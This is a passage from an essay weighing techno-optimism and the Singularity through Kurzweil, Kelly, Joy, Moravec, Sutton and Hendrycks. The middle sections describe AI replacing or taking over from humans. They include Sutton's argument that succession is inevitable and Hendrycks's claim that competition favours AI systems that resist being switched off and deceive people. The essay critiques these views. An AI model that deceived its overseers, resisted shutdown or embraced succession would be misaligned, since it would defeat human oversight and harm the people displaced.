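The improvement is real, and World Bank estimates show an even larger fall in extreme poverty over those years, about two-thirds. But the explanation is doubtful. The Bank credits China with about three-quarters of the worldwide reduction since 1980, and poverty there began to fall when the government let farming families sell their surplus crops. Better seeds, fertilizer and later factories also helped, but none of these doubled in power every year or two. Literacy rose mainly because governments built schools and paid teachers.

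The gains also differ greatly in size. Computing per dollar rose 4,000-fold, while life expectancy worldwide rose by around five years. Sam Kean gives a reason in The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, another review of the 2024 book: "There's no Moore's Law for tomatoes". Plants take time to grow however fast computers become, and researchers must test new drugs on living bodies. AI may yet speed up farming and medicine a great deal, but past improvements in welfare do not show that welfare keeps pace with computing.

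The steady progress in the welfare figures can also hide large risks that people were lucky to survive. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess complains that Kurzweil lacks a sense of the tragic, and points out how close Kennedy and Khrushchev came to nuclear war in October 1962. Had that war broken out, nobody would now be compiling favorable statistics about literacy.

Kurzweil does acknowledge such risks. He writes in the 2024 book that meeting the coming challenges would transform life for the better by 2045, but that "if we fail, our very survival is in question." In 2000 he gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which means the risk of failure could be close to one half.

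### Kelly's small surplus

Kelly expects much less than Kurzweil. He thinks inventions create about as many problems as they solve. For example, ships create shipwrecks, and cheap food creates obesity. But he sees each new problem as an opportunity for another invention, and he thinks every round leaves people with a few more choices. He says people leave supportive communities on beautiful Greek islands and in Cambodian villages for crowded cities because cities offer more choices.

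Migration is good evidence that people value options, though many migrants are escaping debt, drought or war. It is weaker evidence that options are the main good. One person's options can remove another's. A cheap machine for assembling DNA lets a student design a new medicine, but it might also let someone else design a plague. We can't tell whether the world is better off with the machine just by counting options.

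In an essay on protopia, a word he coined in 2011, Kelly describes a future that gets only slightly better each year. He thinks utopia is impossible, because every benefit brings new problems, and undesirable, because one person's utopia would be another's prison. But he thinks the world can be 49 percent terrible and still improve. If people create 1 percent more than they destroy each year, the difference compounds, and over centuries it produces roads, libraries, laws and health care.

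A quantity that grows by 1 percent a year doubles in about 70 years and grows almost 20-fold in 300. But creating 1 percent more than we destroy does not mean growing by 1 percent. Suppose a society with 1,000 units of accumulated benefit creates 101 units in a year and destroys 100. Its total grows by only 0.1 percent, and at that rate would take almost 700 years to double. To grow by 1 percent, it would have to create 110 units.

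The split of 51 to 49 is different again, because it describes the balance of good and bad in the world at one moment. It would stay the same if the good and the bad grew equally fast, which might happen, since Kelly believes that more powerful inventions create more powerful problems.

Compounding also depends on avoiding a loss that people cannot recover from. If a war destroyed half of everything, growth of 1 percent a year would replace it in about 70 years, but no growth could follow a catastrophe that ended civilization for good. The table gives the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe if the risk is the same every year.

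| Years | Benefit at 1% growth (start = 1) | Chance of no catastrophe, 0.1% yearly risk | Chance of no catastrophe, 1% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 90% | 37% |
| 300 | 19.8 | 74% | 5% |
| 1,000 | about 21,000 | 37% | 0.004% |

With a yearly risk of 1 percent, the average over all possible futures hardly changes. That average includes a few magnificent futures, but nearly all the others have no people in them. Reducing the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent improves the average almost as much as doubling the growth rate, and makes it far more likely that people will be around to benefit. Kelly accepts the general point, writing that protopia works only if nothing interrupts the compounding. He wants institutions that track asteroids, monitor nuclear weapons and deal with climate change.

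Kelly also assumes in his sums that gains in one place can make up for losses in another, which is hard to maintain for extinct species. He thinks the technium and nature can generally coexist. Many industries need clean water, so he says the technium wants clean water too, though a factory that needs clean water at its intake can still dump waste downstream. The one exception he concedes is that the technium "seems to be insensitive to species elimination", because it destroys habitats, and he calls this a real problem.

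Kelly helped found a project to catalog every species on Earth. When he described it in 2007, biologists knew of about 1.7 million, and guesses at the total ranged from 3 million to 100 million. He hoped that genetic engineering would eventually make species valuable to the technium, because their DNA would be useful. But once a company has sequenced a frog's genes, it no longer needs the frog or its forest.

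### Joy's call to give up some technologies

The best-known challenge to Kurzweil's optimism came from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy met Kurzweil in 1998, left with part of the manuscript of Kurzweil's next book, and was alarmed by it. *Why the future doesn’t need us* (Joy, 2000) warns about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered germ or a microscopic robot could multiply. Joy also feared that these technologies would eventually require only knowledge, unlike nuclear weapons, which take rare materials and large facilities to build.

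He quoted an earlier warning from Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, that tiny self-copying machines might consume the living world, a danger known as "gray goo". Drexler added that such machines might be superior in an evolutionary sense without being valuable, which makes them a modern version of Huxley's lichens.

Joy called for relinquishment, by which he meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for some kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. He admitted that commercial research would be much harder to inspect, and he wanted scientists to take an oath like the one doctors take.

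In his reply, *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that the dangers are real but thought broad bans would fail. Nanotechnology results from thousands of separate projects to make things smaller, so there is no single program to stop. A ban would also deny treatments to people with cancer and push research underground, where the least responsible people would control it.

Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers would agree, for example, not to build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another safeguard would require every self-copying machine to get its copying instructions from a secure central computer, which could withhold them.

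The history of biological weapons partly supports each man. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then ran a huge secret weapons program, much as Kurzweil would have predicted. But most countries did give up such weapons, and the treaty made it shameful to have them. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists urged colleagues never to create "mirror bacteria". The molecules of these bacteria would be mirror images of those in ordinary life, and immune systems might fail to recognize them. Some of the scientists had earlier hoped to build such cells. The group proposed giving up this one line of research without restricting the rest of biology, which is very close to what Kurzweil recommended.

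The two men disagreed most about defense. In a statement reproduced in the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), Kurzweil said that defensive technologies would grow in power along with the dangers. His main example was the computer virus. He estimated that antivirus software and other protections had kept the damage far below 0.1 percent of the benefit from computers. He added that people would respond much more intensely to a threat that could kill them.

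Defenders probably would respond more intensely, but they may still fail. Suppose a defense stops 99 of every 100 attacks, and there are 50 attacks a year. On average, one gets through every two years. After a computer virus, companies can restore their files from backups and install a patch, but deaths in an epidemic can't be reversed. Joy also feared that the defenses themselves would be dangerous. An artificial immune system for the planet might attack healthy life, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body.

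The 2024 book still relies on defensive technology. According to the Cato Institute's review, Kurzweil wants protective "blue goo" in place around the world before any gray goo starts to spread, and hopes that AI will help scientists design vaccines soon after they sequence a new virus. But his most encouraging example of reduced danger is the fall in active nuclear warheads from 64,449 in 1986 to about 9,440. Governments achieved that by negotiating limits and dismantling weapons, a partial version of Joy's remedy, rather than by inventing a defense.

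### People merged with machines

Kurzweil's most basic reason for optimism is that he expects people and machines to merge. In his 2024 book, he predicts that by the late 2030s nanobots in the bloodstream will connect brains to computers and that "our thinking itself will be largely nonbiological." Superhuman intelligence would then be less of a threat because people would have it themselves.

Kean doubts that the connection would work. Kurzweil himself says that IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, had ludicrous second and third guesses behind its correct answers, and Kean asks how a brain could simply plug into something that works so differently. That may turn out to be an engineering problem, since implants already let some paralyzed people control a computer, but it is harder to say what would be left of the person.

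Suppose the machine part of someone's thinking equals the biological part in 2035 and doubles every year after that. By 2045 the biological part is about 0.1 percent of the whole. If the machine part shares the person's memories, concerns and capacity for feeling, the person has grown. If it feels nothing, almost all of the thinking happens without anyone experiencing it, and friends might not notice the difference. Joy expected that people who moved into machines would lose their humanity in the process. When he put his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, but this doesn't show that the changes would be improvements, since people can get used to losses too.

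Kurzweil argues in the 2024 book that if an AI declares itself conscious, we have no ethical basis for insisting that only biological beings can be conscious. This is a good reason to treat such a machine with care but little reason to replace one's own brain, because being unable to rule out that a machine is conscious is very different from knowing that it is.

### People living beside machines

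In Kelly's account, the technium eventually becomes independent, like a grown child leaving home, which suggests that people and machines will live side by side. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicts that superhuman intelligences will seem like "transcendent servants" to people who decline to merge with machines. He says that meeting the needs of this "revered biological legacy" would take only a trivial part of the machines' intellectual power.

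But something may go unprotected even when protecting it is cheap. In 2012 the conservation economist Donal McCarthy and colleagues estimated that reducing the extinction risk of every threatened bird species would cost about $1 billion a year. Only 12 percent of that was being spent, though the sum was trivial for the world economy and most people like birds. Machines would have to care about us more reliably than we care about birds, and Kurzweil assumes they will when he uses the word "revered."

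People might also lose control to machines that are not hostile. Kurzweil's 1999 book quotes a passage in which people let computers make more and more decisions because the computers decide better. Eventually society becomes too complicated for people to run, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. Joy was dismayed to see merit in the passage, which turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kurzweil had quoted it to answer it. Neither Kurzweil nor Joy thought that Kaczynski's crimes made the reasoning wrong.

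Under this scenario people might be healthy and rich. They might even have more options than now of most of the kinds Kelly counts, such as careers, places to live and tools for making art. But they would have lost the option of running their own society, and it is hard to say how many other options that is worth.

### People replaced by machines

Moravec predicted in 1988 that human culture would continue without human genes, and his 1999 book *Robot* explains how robots might replace people. In a passage Joy quotes, the book compares people to the marsupials of South America. When a land bridge joined the continents, better-adapted mammals arrived from the north and displaced almost all of the marsupials. Moravec argues that in a completely free market, robot companies would compete for land, energy and materials, driving up prices until people could no longer afford to live.

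Moravec's biological example is weaker than he thought. The exchange of animals took millions of years rather than thousands, many of South America's pouched predators seem to have died out before their northern rivals arrived, and about a hundred species of opossum still live in Latin America. But his economic argument doesn't depend on the biology. If 20 people could live off a field and pay $10,000 a year in rent, while a robot company could earn $100,000 a year by covering it with solar panels, the owner would rent it to the company, even if the company meant those people no harm. Moravec's forecast still leaves room for politics, because he thought that governments could tax the robot industries and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long time.

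Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, thinks people should accept being succeeded. He explained why in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" and again in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that nobody governs humanity as a whole or can settle how the world should be run. He also expects researchers to eventually work out how intelligence works and to continue past the human level. Over time, he thinks, the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. He concludes that digital intelligence or enhanced humans will inevitably take over from people as they are now.

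Sutton places this change in a cosmic sequence much like Kurzweil's, in which stars lead to life and life leads to beings designed by intelligence. He says people can choose to regard the machines as their offspring and take pride in them, or to be horrified.

Each step in Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable is open to doubt, especially the last, since the most intelligent people seldom run countries. Even if he is right that succession will happen, it does not follow that it will be good. If, as he assumes, nobody can coordinate humanity well enough to prevent succession, it is hard to see who will ensure that the successors deserve our pride. Parents' pride depends on their children turning out kind or brave, and would not survive a child taking their house and leaving them to starve.

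Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that the successors may well turn out badly. His 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argues that AI systems meet the same conditions for evolution as living things, because they vary, new versions keep many features of old ones, and some versions spread more than others. He expects competition between companies and between armies to favor systems that gain influence, resist being switched off, and deceive people when doing so helps them. He calls such systems selfish, meaning that they spread to the detriment of others, whether or not they have feelings.

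Suppose one company's AI agent asks permission before each risky step, and a rival's agent goes ahead and finishes in half the time. If customers prefer the faster agent, the cautious company has to copy it or lose customers, even though every designer may dislike the result. Deliberate design distinguishes technology from biological evolution, but it does not necessarily protect people, because the designers are under selection too.

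Huxley gave a counterexample in 1893, when he noted that people had turned "the brother of the wolf" into a guardian of sheep by choosing which animals to breed. Competition has not made airliners dangerous either, because crashes are public and regulators can ground a plane. Selection by people works when they can see the trait they care about and agree to act on it. Hendrycks's argument is most worrying for deception, because a deceptive system hides the trait that people would need to see. He recommends giving AI systems safer goals, limiting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation, so he does not regard the outcome as fixed.

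Like the machines that George Eliot imagined, Moravec's robots and Hendrycks's selfish machines could continue evolution in every sense except the one about values. They would probably have more of Kurzweil's order than we do, since their information would fit their purposes extremely well. They might even have more of Kelly's options, if it makes sense to say that such machines have options. But every human being could be dead. Some people would accept this if the machines were conscious and lived well, though it would still be a disaster for the people they displaced. Accepting it is a serious position, but it depends on what the machines would be like, and we can't learn that from their place in a long evolutionary sequence.

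### What a sound optimism needs

The philosopher John Danaher gives a way to judge these arguments in *Techno-Optimism* (2022). He defines techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in making good prevail over bad. A defender of this view needs to say what the facts are or will be, which values to judge them by, why good prevails by those values, and what role technology plays in that.

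Another philosopher, Peter Königs, objects that Danaher's definition is too strict, because an optimist need only think that technology makes the world better. Kelly meets both definitions, though his 51 percent only just meets Danaher's. Kurzweil predicts that good will prevail by an enormous margin, but he has put the odds of getting there at only somewhat better than even. He is therefore more optimistic than Kelly about how good the future could be, while openly admitting that everything might be lost.

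Danaher suggests answering disagreements about values by showing that life has improved on many measures at once. Kurzweil's figures on poverty, literacy and health show this quite well for people. But the result depends on whose lives are counted, and it may be different for anyone who gives much weight to the suffering of farmed animals. Farmers now raise and kill more than 80 billion land animals a year, many of them in cramped sheds that modern technology made possible.

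Danaher also says that machines alone are not enough. A society has to produce ideas, choose among them and turn the chosen ones into things people can use. Markets select what is profitable, democracies what is popular, and scientists what stands up to testing. None of these methods directly selects what is good for people, although what they select often is. Huxley's distinction between the fittest and the best therefore applies to inventions too.

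For this reason Danaher rejects strong optimism and defends a modest kind based on human agency. He argues that a good future is possible, that it depends partly on what people do together, and that believing this makes them more likely to act. He cites studies in which patients with HIV or breast cancer who believed they could influence their health tended to do better. Those studies may not carry over to whole societies, because the same hope that helps a patient take her medicine regularly may lead an investor to decide that a safety test is a waste of money. Danaher's modest optimism avoids some of that danger because it requires people to build better institutions as well as to hope.

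Kelly's protopia comes fairly close to meeting this standard, since it depends on people preventing disasters and correcting the harms of each invention. Kurzweil's words are harder to reconcile with it. He said in 2003 that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics "cannot be stopped". He ended his reply to Joy by urging people to use technology to advance human values, while admitting that people do not seem to agree on those values. But he also wants laws, ethical standards and defenses, all of which people would have to choose.

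Some later optimists accepted the trend but dropped the warnings. The investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 lists both Kurzweil and Kelly among its "patron saints". It calls for deliberately speeding up technology to ensure "the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns", although a real law would hold without deliberate effort. It also counts "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas it opposes, whereas Kurzweil devoted a chapter to the perils. A 2022 statement of effective accelerationism, an online movement that Andreessen also praises, went further. It declared no particular allegiance to biological life and urged people to follow the "will of the universe" toward civilizations that capture more energy, a position to which Huxley's objection fully applies.

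Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with an essay called "My techno-optimism". He agreed that technology had done immense good, but he wanted people to choose which kinds to speed up. He favored defensive technologies, including vaccines, systems that clean indoor air, and software that is harder to attack.

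## Sudden break or gradual change: Kelly against Kurzweil

Kurzweil says that technology smoothly continues biological evolution, but in his 2001 essay he also calls the Singularity "a rupture in the fabric of human history", and these two descriptions seem to conflict. Kelly agrees that technology continues evolution but rejects the idea of a rupture. They disagree partly about what the word means and partly about what could slow down a machine more intelligent than any person.

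### What the Singularity is supposed to be

In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), the philosopher Max More distinguishes three ideas of the singularity. The first is a wall, a date beyond which nobody today can say anything useful about the future. The second is a takeover, in which human-level AI leads almost at once to superhuman AI and people have no guaranteed place afterward. The third, which More himself expected, is a surge, in which change transforms human life within a historically short time but never becomes infinite, and different people go through it at different times.

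Vinge, who popularized the word "singularity", thought the change might come "in the blink of an eye". He did not think anything would become infinite, and when the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on the idea in 1998, Vinge replied that the word's false suggestion of infinity was probably its greatest weakness. He expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be much safer. Most of the critics in that discussion disputed his claim that people could not understand what came afterward. Hanson argued that any creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels at least in outline, and Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer.

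Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. The usefulness of software might rise only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so that every tenfold increase in speed adds the same small amount. He suggested watching how people build the largest programs. He would bet on this failure if they kept specifying every step, but if they turned to less predictable methods that resemble biology, the Singularity was probably on its way. Modern AI fits the second description, since developers train it instead of writing out its rules.

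Kurzweil told More that he too expected a surge. In an online conversation, *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), he predicted that machines would reach human intelligence by 2029 but that technology would not "tear the fabric of human understanding" until the mid-2040s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist in the audience, asked why the gap was so long. Kurzweil answered that the machines would need time to multiply, improve and combine with nanotechnology. If their capacity doubled every year, it would grow about 65,000-fold in those sixteen years. Vinge thought the second and third generations of machines might follow within weeks.

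Kurzweil's equations produce either rapid growth or a sudden break, depending on a small change in their assumptions. His model makes computing power proportional to knowledge. Moravec pointed out that independent inventions multiply one another's effects. For example, an algorithm that halves the work, a chip design that doubles the output and a circuit that doubles the number of components together give an eightfold gain. Moravec therefore tried making computing power grow exponentially with knowledge, which sends both to infinity at a fixed date. But inventions also make one another obsolete, so the two men agreed that the true relationship lay somewhere between proportional and exponential.

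Knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time if its growth is proportional to knowledge raised to any power above 1. If knowledge now grows by 10 percent a year, it becomes infinite in 100 years with a power of 1.1, and in ten years with a power of 2. Kurzweil assumed that the real process would stop just short of infinity.

More doubted that society could change as fast as the equations predicted. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity rose noticeably in the mid-1990s, because they first had to reorganize their work. Kurzweil replied that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely disturbed the trends in technology. This answers doubts about the pace of invention, but More doubted how quickly society could put inventions to use. Kurzweil's other reply, that people adopt each new technology faster than the last, addresses that doubt more directly.

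| | How long the change takes | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Possibly weeks | How fast machines can design better machines |
| Kurzweil | About sixteen years | Exponential growth in computing and related technologies |
| More | Decades, in stages | Organizations, culture and the slower technologies |
| Kelly | No identifiable moment | Experiments and the physical world |

On speed, then, Kurzweil stands between Vinge and Kelly.

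### A smooth curve with explosive effects

Kelly opened the direct exchange in 2006 with an essay on The Technium. Apart from the dispute over Kevin Drum's extension of the milestone chart, he objected on mathematical grounds that an exponential curve has no special point. On a chart that ends today, the last few years look almost vertical. If the chart is extended by ten years, those same years look like a gentle slope, and the near-vertical part is again at the end. He concluded that the Singularity is a mirage that moves with the observer.

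Kurzweil agreed that the growth is smooth and looks the same at every point, but he said that its effects do not look the same. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew by the same factor, from 10 million computers to 80 million, and changed the world.

This answer works because human beings provide a fixed standard of comparison. A network matters more once it reaches a large share of its potential users, and water on a steady flame warms gradually but boils at 100 degrees. If the capacity of machines doubles every year, it takes about 13 years to go from 1 percent of humanity's total to 100 times that total, and those years would be special however anyone drew the curve. Kelly is right that the curve alone cannot show that a threshold exists. Kurzweil needs separate evidence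 for the threshold, and for his claim that machines which pass it can quickly change the world.

Kurzweil also said that his comparison with a black hole's event horizon has nothing to do with infinity. Four years earlier, in his exchange with More, he had used the same horizon to illustrate the wall of infinite change. The newer version is better because a distant observer can see nothing beyond the horizon, but a traveler falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing it. The same change could therefore be a sudden break for people who stay as they are and gradual for people who merge with machines.

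Kurzweil has not been consistent about the people who stay as they are, though. In his 2001 conversation on Edge, he said that they "really won't notice it", except that machine intelligence will seem to be their servant. If they hardly notice the change, and the people who take part in it experience it as continuous, it is not much of a rupture.

### Whether anyone would notice

Kelly thinks nobody can see such a transition from inside. He tells a story about people around a campfire 100,000 years ago. One of them announces excitedly that they are all talking, with words, and a friend assumes he has been drinking. Kelly expects life over the next hundred years to feel ordinary while something new develops, until people realize it has been there for some time.

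The example of language cannot settle the disagreement between Kelly and Kurzweil, because they disagree about the speed of change, and slow changes are the ones that go unnoticed. Language probably developed over so many generations that no speaker knew much more of it than their parents did. Faster changes are easier to notice. People who were born before the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 and lived to watch the Moon landing knew that technology had changed during their lives.

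Mathematicians noticed when AI began solving famous open problems in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the blogger djbinder describes most of them as "shocked and disoriented". The shock may not last. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting on one of Kurzweil's talks, asked whether the Singularity would seem mundane once people had achieved it, since inventions lose their wonder when people understand them. That would partly support Kelly's view, although people would have noticed the change first.

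### Minds that build better minds

A runaway process also needs a mind able to start it, and Kelly distinguishes three types of mind. A Type 1 mind can imagine another intelligence but cannot build its own equal. A Type 2 mind can build its equal but nothing substantially smarter. A Type 3 mind can build one smart enough to build something smarter still. A chimpanzee is far smarter than an ant but cannot make anything smarter than itself. Kelly says that people assume their own minds are Type 3, but that nobody has shown this.

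Kurzweil replied that chimpanzees fall just short of a threshold. He estimated that a few tens of thousands of bytes of genetic information gave humans a larger brain and a thumb that can handle objects precisely. These allowed people to make tools, which they could use to study and copy their own intelligence.

Kelly's types describe single minds, but large teams build AI with the help of computers, libraries and chip factories, and Kelly counts all of these as part of the technium. Each engineer could be Type 1 while the technium is Type 3. AI also already contributes to its own improvement. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a survey of discoveries made with AI, cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that sped up one of the calculations used to train the company's Gemini models by 23 percent. This cut Gemini's training time by only 1 percent.

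Even a Type 3 mind need not cause an explosion. The writer Ramez Naam suggested that the difficulty of designing a mind might rise with the square of its intelligence, and said that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design only a mind 70 percent as intelligent as itself. His assumption gives a different result. If the team's intelligence is 1, building a mind of intelligence 2 is a task of difficulty 4. The new AI can do twice as much work in the same time, so it can manage a task of difficulty 8, which yields an intelligence of about 2.8. The next generations reach 3.4, 3.7 and 3.8, and none passes 4. Each machine is smarter than its maker, but progress levels off unless somebody adds more hardware or time.

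### The likeness to the Rapture

Kelly compared the Singularity to the Rapture, in which some Christians expect to go bodily to heaven without dying. Believers in either expect repaired bodies, greater wisdom and an end to death, soon and all at once. Max More had worried about the same resemblance in 2002. He saw advocates of longer life who apparently neither exercised nor ate well, because they hoped medicine would cure aging in time. He called people who wait to be saved in this way "Passive Singularitarians".

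Kurzweil shared More's dislike of passivity but suggested that people may long for salvation in order to anticipate the Singularity. More asked who could have given them such an inclination. Natural selection could not have done so, because it cannot prepare a species for something that has not happened yet.

Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil himself was too passive. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002), he complained that Kurzweil only wanted to predict the Singularity and met the idea of influencing it with "blank incomprehension". The complaint was somewhat unfair, since Kurzweil had already proposed safeguards for nanotechnology in his reply to Bill Joy.

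A forecast can resemble a religious hope and still be correct, so the resemblance is only a reason to check the reasoning carefully. Kelly argues more convincingly that AI would not necessarily lead to immortality, because human minds might not be portable to other bodies and superhuman intelligence might not be enough to overcome death quickly.

### Thinkism

Kelly developed that last doubt in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on The Technium. He imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday. He asks what happens the next day and answers, "not much." He quotes a believer's scenario in which the AI takes only hours to work out how proteins fold, emails orders to laboratories, and receives the parts of a self-assembling nanomachine by courier two days later.

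"Thinkism" is Kelly's name for the belief that intelligence alone solves problems. He argues that scientists lack most of the data they would need to stop aging, and that nobody can get it just by thinking about published work. They need experiments, and experiments on living things have to wait for cells to grow and bodies to age. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly does not deny that AI would speed up science, but he expects the speed of physical processes to limit how fast it can advance.

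Part of the believer's scenario has since come true, in a way that supports both sides. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. Biologists had worked on the problem for half a century. The program got far more out of the existing data than people had, but it had to learn from roughly 170,000 structures that researchers had determined by experiment over several decades.

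Michael Anissimov, a writer on the Singularity, answered Kelly in *Think Twice* (2013) by arguing that people often have all the information they need but fail to use it. The Romans had the materials for hot-air balloons, but the first historic flight took place in 1783. Lenses were common for centuries before anyone saw a cell through one. He also cited a study in which half the participants recognized Napoleon in a picture of 42 pixels.

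The Napoleon example shows less than Anissimov thinks. The participants already knew what Napoleon looked like, so they needed only enough pixels to pick out his face from others they knew. Someone who had never seen him could not have drawn a good portrait from those pixels. An AI that knows a lot of biology may likewise need little new data to choose between known possibilities, but much more to find something no one has thought of.

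Anissimov also argues that an AI could improve the experiments themselves by making them faster, smaller and better chosen, and by running many at once. One robotic system he describes tests 1,536 chemicals in a single cycle, using 23 billionths of a liter of each. This is a strong reply where experiments are slow because researchers are slow or equipment is scarce, but a weaker one where the experiment has to measure what happens over a long time. To learn whether a drug is safe for ten years, someone has to take it for ten years, unless doctors find an early sign that reliably predicts the result. Even a mind that ran ten million times faster than ours, as Anissimov imagines, would have to wait a year for the results of a one-year trial.

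Simulation might avoid the wait. When Kelly reissued the essay in his newsletter, a reader objected that scientists increasingly experiment on digital copies of the world, where the experiment is itself the thinking. Kelly had answered this in 2017 by noting that a model runs faster than reality only because it leaves something out. He is right, but the omission often does not matter. Astronomers can calculate an eclipse a century ahead in a moment because they can ignore everything about the Moon except its mass and motion, whereas biologists do not yet know which parts of a human body they can ignore.

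### Proofs in hours, drugs in years

Mathematics needs no experiments with cells or particle colliders, so thinking alone should work best there, and in 2026 it did. djbinder reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

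OpenAI had released papers on 372 problems in early October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model solved 63 percent of these completely and special cases of another 27 percent, using an average of about three hours of computing per problem. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it completely solved roughly 6 percent of them. Kelly had predicted that a smarter-than-human AI would make no instant discoveries in its first minute, hour, day or even year, and he was wrong about mathematics.

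Medicine looks much more as he expected. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had given the first patient in a final-stage trial rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company found the drug with the help of AI. The Chinese finance site 金融界 (2026) reports that the trial will follow 320 patients at 47 centers for 52 weeks. Its main measure is how much lung capacity they lose in a year, so a better way of finding drugs does not shorten the trial.

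Drug trials limit how much time AI can save, even if it makes discovery instantaneous. If finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight, instant discovery shortens the process from twelve years to eight. Anissimov's methods might also shorten testing, for example by dropping bad candidates earlier.

Even a quickly proved result takes time to put to use. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a calculation engineers use constantly, but by far too little to matter in practice. He still expects some of the ideas to be useful once people or machines understand and apply them.

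Factors other than slow experiments also limit progress. The August survey that cites AlphaEvolve found a sharp rise in discoveries of security flaws. OpenSSL, a program that encrypts Internet traffic, had 6 reported flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. But the survey found no clear acceleration in optimization, such as making chess programs stronger or training small AI models faster, although computers can test such improvements quickly. It suggests that people may have spent less on these problems, that the problems may suit AI less well, or that companies may be keeping their best results secret.

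The Singularity depends most on AI research, which falls between mathematics and medicine in its reliance on experiments. Its experiments need no living cells, and researchers can try many ideas on small models. But they also need to know whether an idea works at full size, and training a large model can take months. If small tests predict large ones well, AI research could make a lot of progress very quickly through thinking and computing. If not, each generation of AI will have to wait for expensive experiments, as Kelly expects.

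### Kelly's case against superhuman AI

In his 2017 essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", Kelly listed five assumptions that he saw behind fears of an AI takeover and countered them with five "heresies".

| Assumption | Kelly's heresy |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless |
| Engineers will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like ours | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs will not be either |
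| Silicon can reproduce human intelligence | Cost will limit the copying of human thought in other materials |
| Intelligence can expand without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| Exploding intelligence can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

To support his claim that intelligence has many dimensions, Kelly points out that squirrels can remember where they hid several thousand acorns. Squirrels, dolphins and octopuses can't be ranked on a single scale. But one mind could still be better than another on nearly every dimension, as an adult is better than a toddler at nearly every athletic skill.

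Kelly also asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied by email that intelligence rises by levels, and that each new level takes exponentially more computation and more complex algorithms. If each level needs ten times as much computing as the one before, and the available computing doubles every year, a new level arrives every three years and four months. Kelly called this almost the opposite of an explosion, and it closely resembles the logarithmic rule that Vinge had offered as a way for the Singularity to fail. Kurzweil can still expect explosive effects if one of the levels is human intelligence, but they would come from crossing that threshold, not from accelerating growth in intelligence.

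Kelly bases his view of general-purpose minds on the engineering rule that nothing can be best at everything. He compares a general AI to a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs but none of them very well. This argument looks much weaker now, because the AI systems that solve open mathematical problems were developed from chatbots, and the same models write software and draft letters. Specialized programs still beat them at some tasks, such as chess, but a general system only has to be better than people.

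Kelly's point about silicon mainly counts against Kurzweil's hope of moving human minds into machines. In theory one computer can carry out any calculation that another can, but it may take impossibly long. Kelly infers that only something like living brain tissue will think much like a brain and as fast. He expects machines to think in alien ways, just as airplanes fly without flapping their wings. But airplanes also fly much faster than birds, so machines that think differently from people might still outperform them.

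Kelly then asks why humans could not already be at the maximum of intelligence. Kurzweil's argument requires plenty of room above human intelligence, not infinite intelligence, and that room probably exists. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal and an adult brain runs on about 20 watts, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse and draw far more power. Humans may also be close to the least intelligent creatures that could build a technological civilization, since we are the first species on Earth to have done it.

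In the fifth heresy, Kelly repeats his argument against thinkism. He expects "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion", meaning that many new kinds of mind will appear, as many new kinds of animal did in the Cambrian period. He ends by admitting he could be wrong. He puts the chance of an AI singularity above zero and supports work on giving AI values that match ours, but does not want such an unlikely event to guide policy as a whole.

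### Allen and Greaves on understanding the brain

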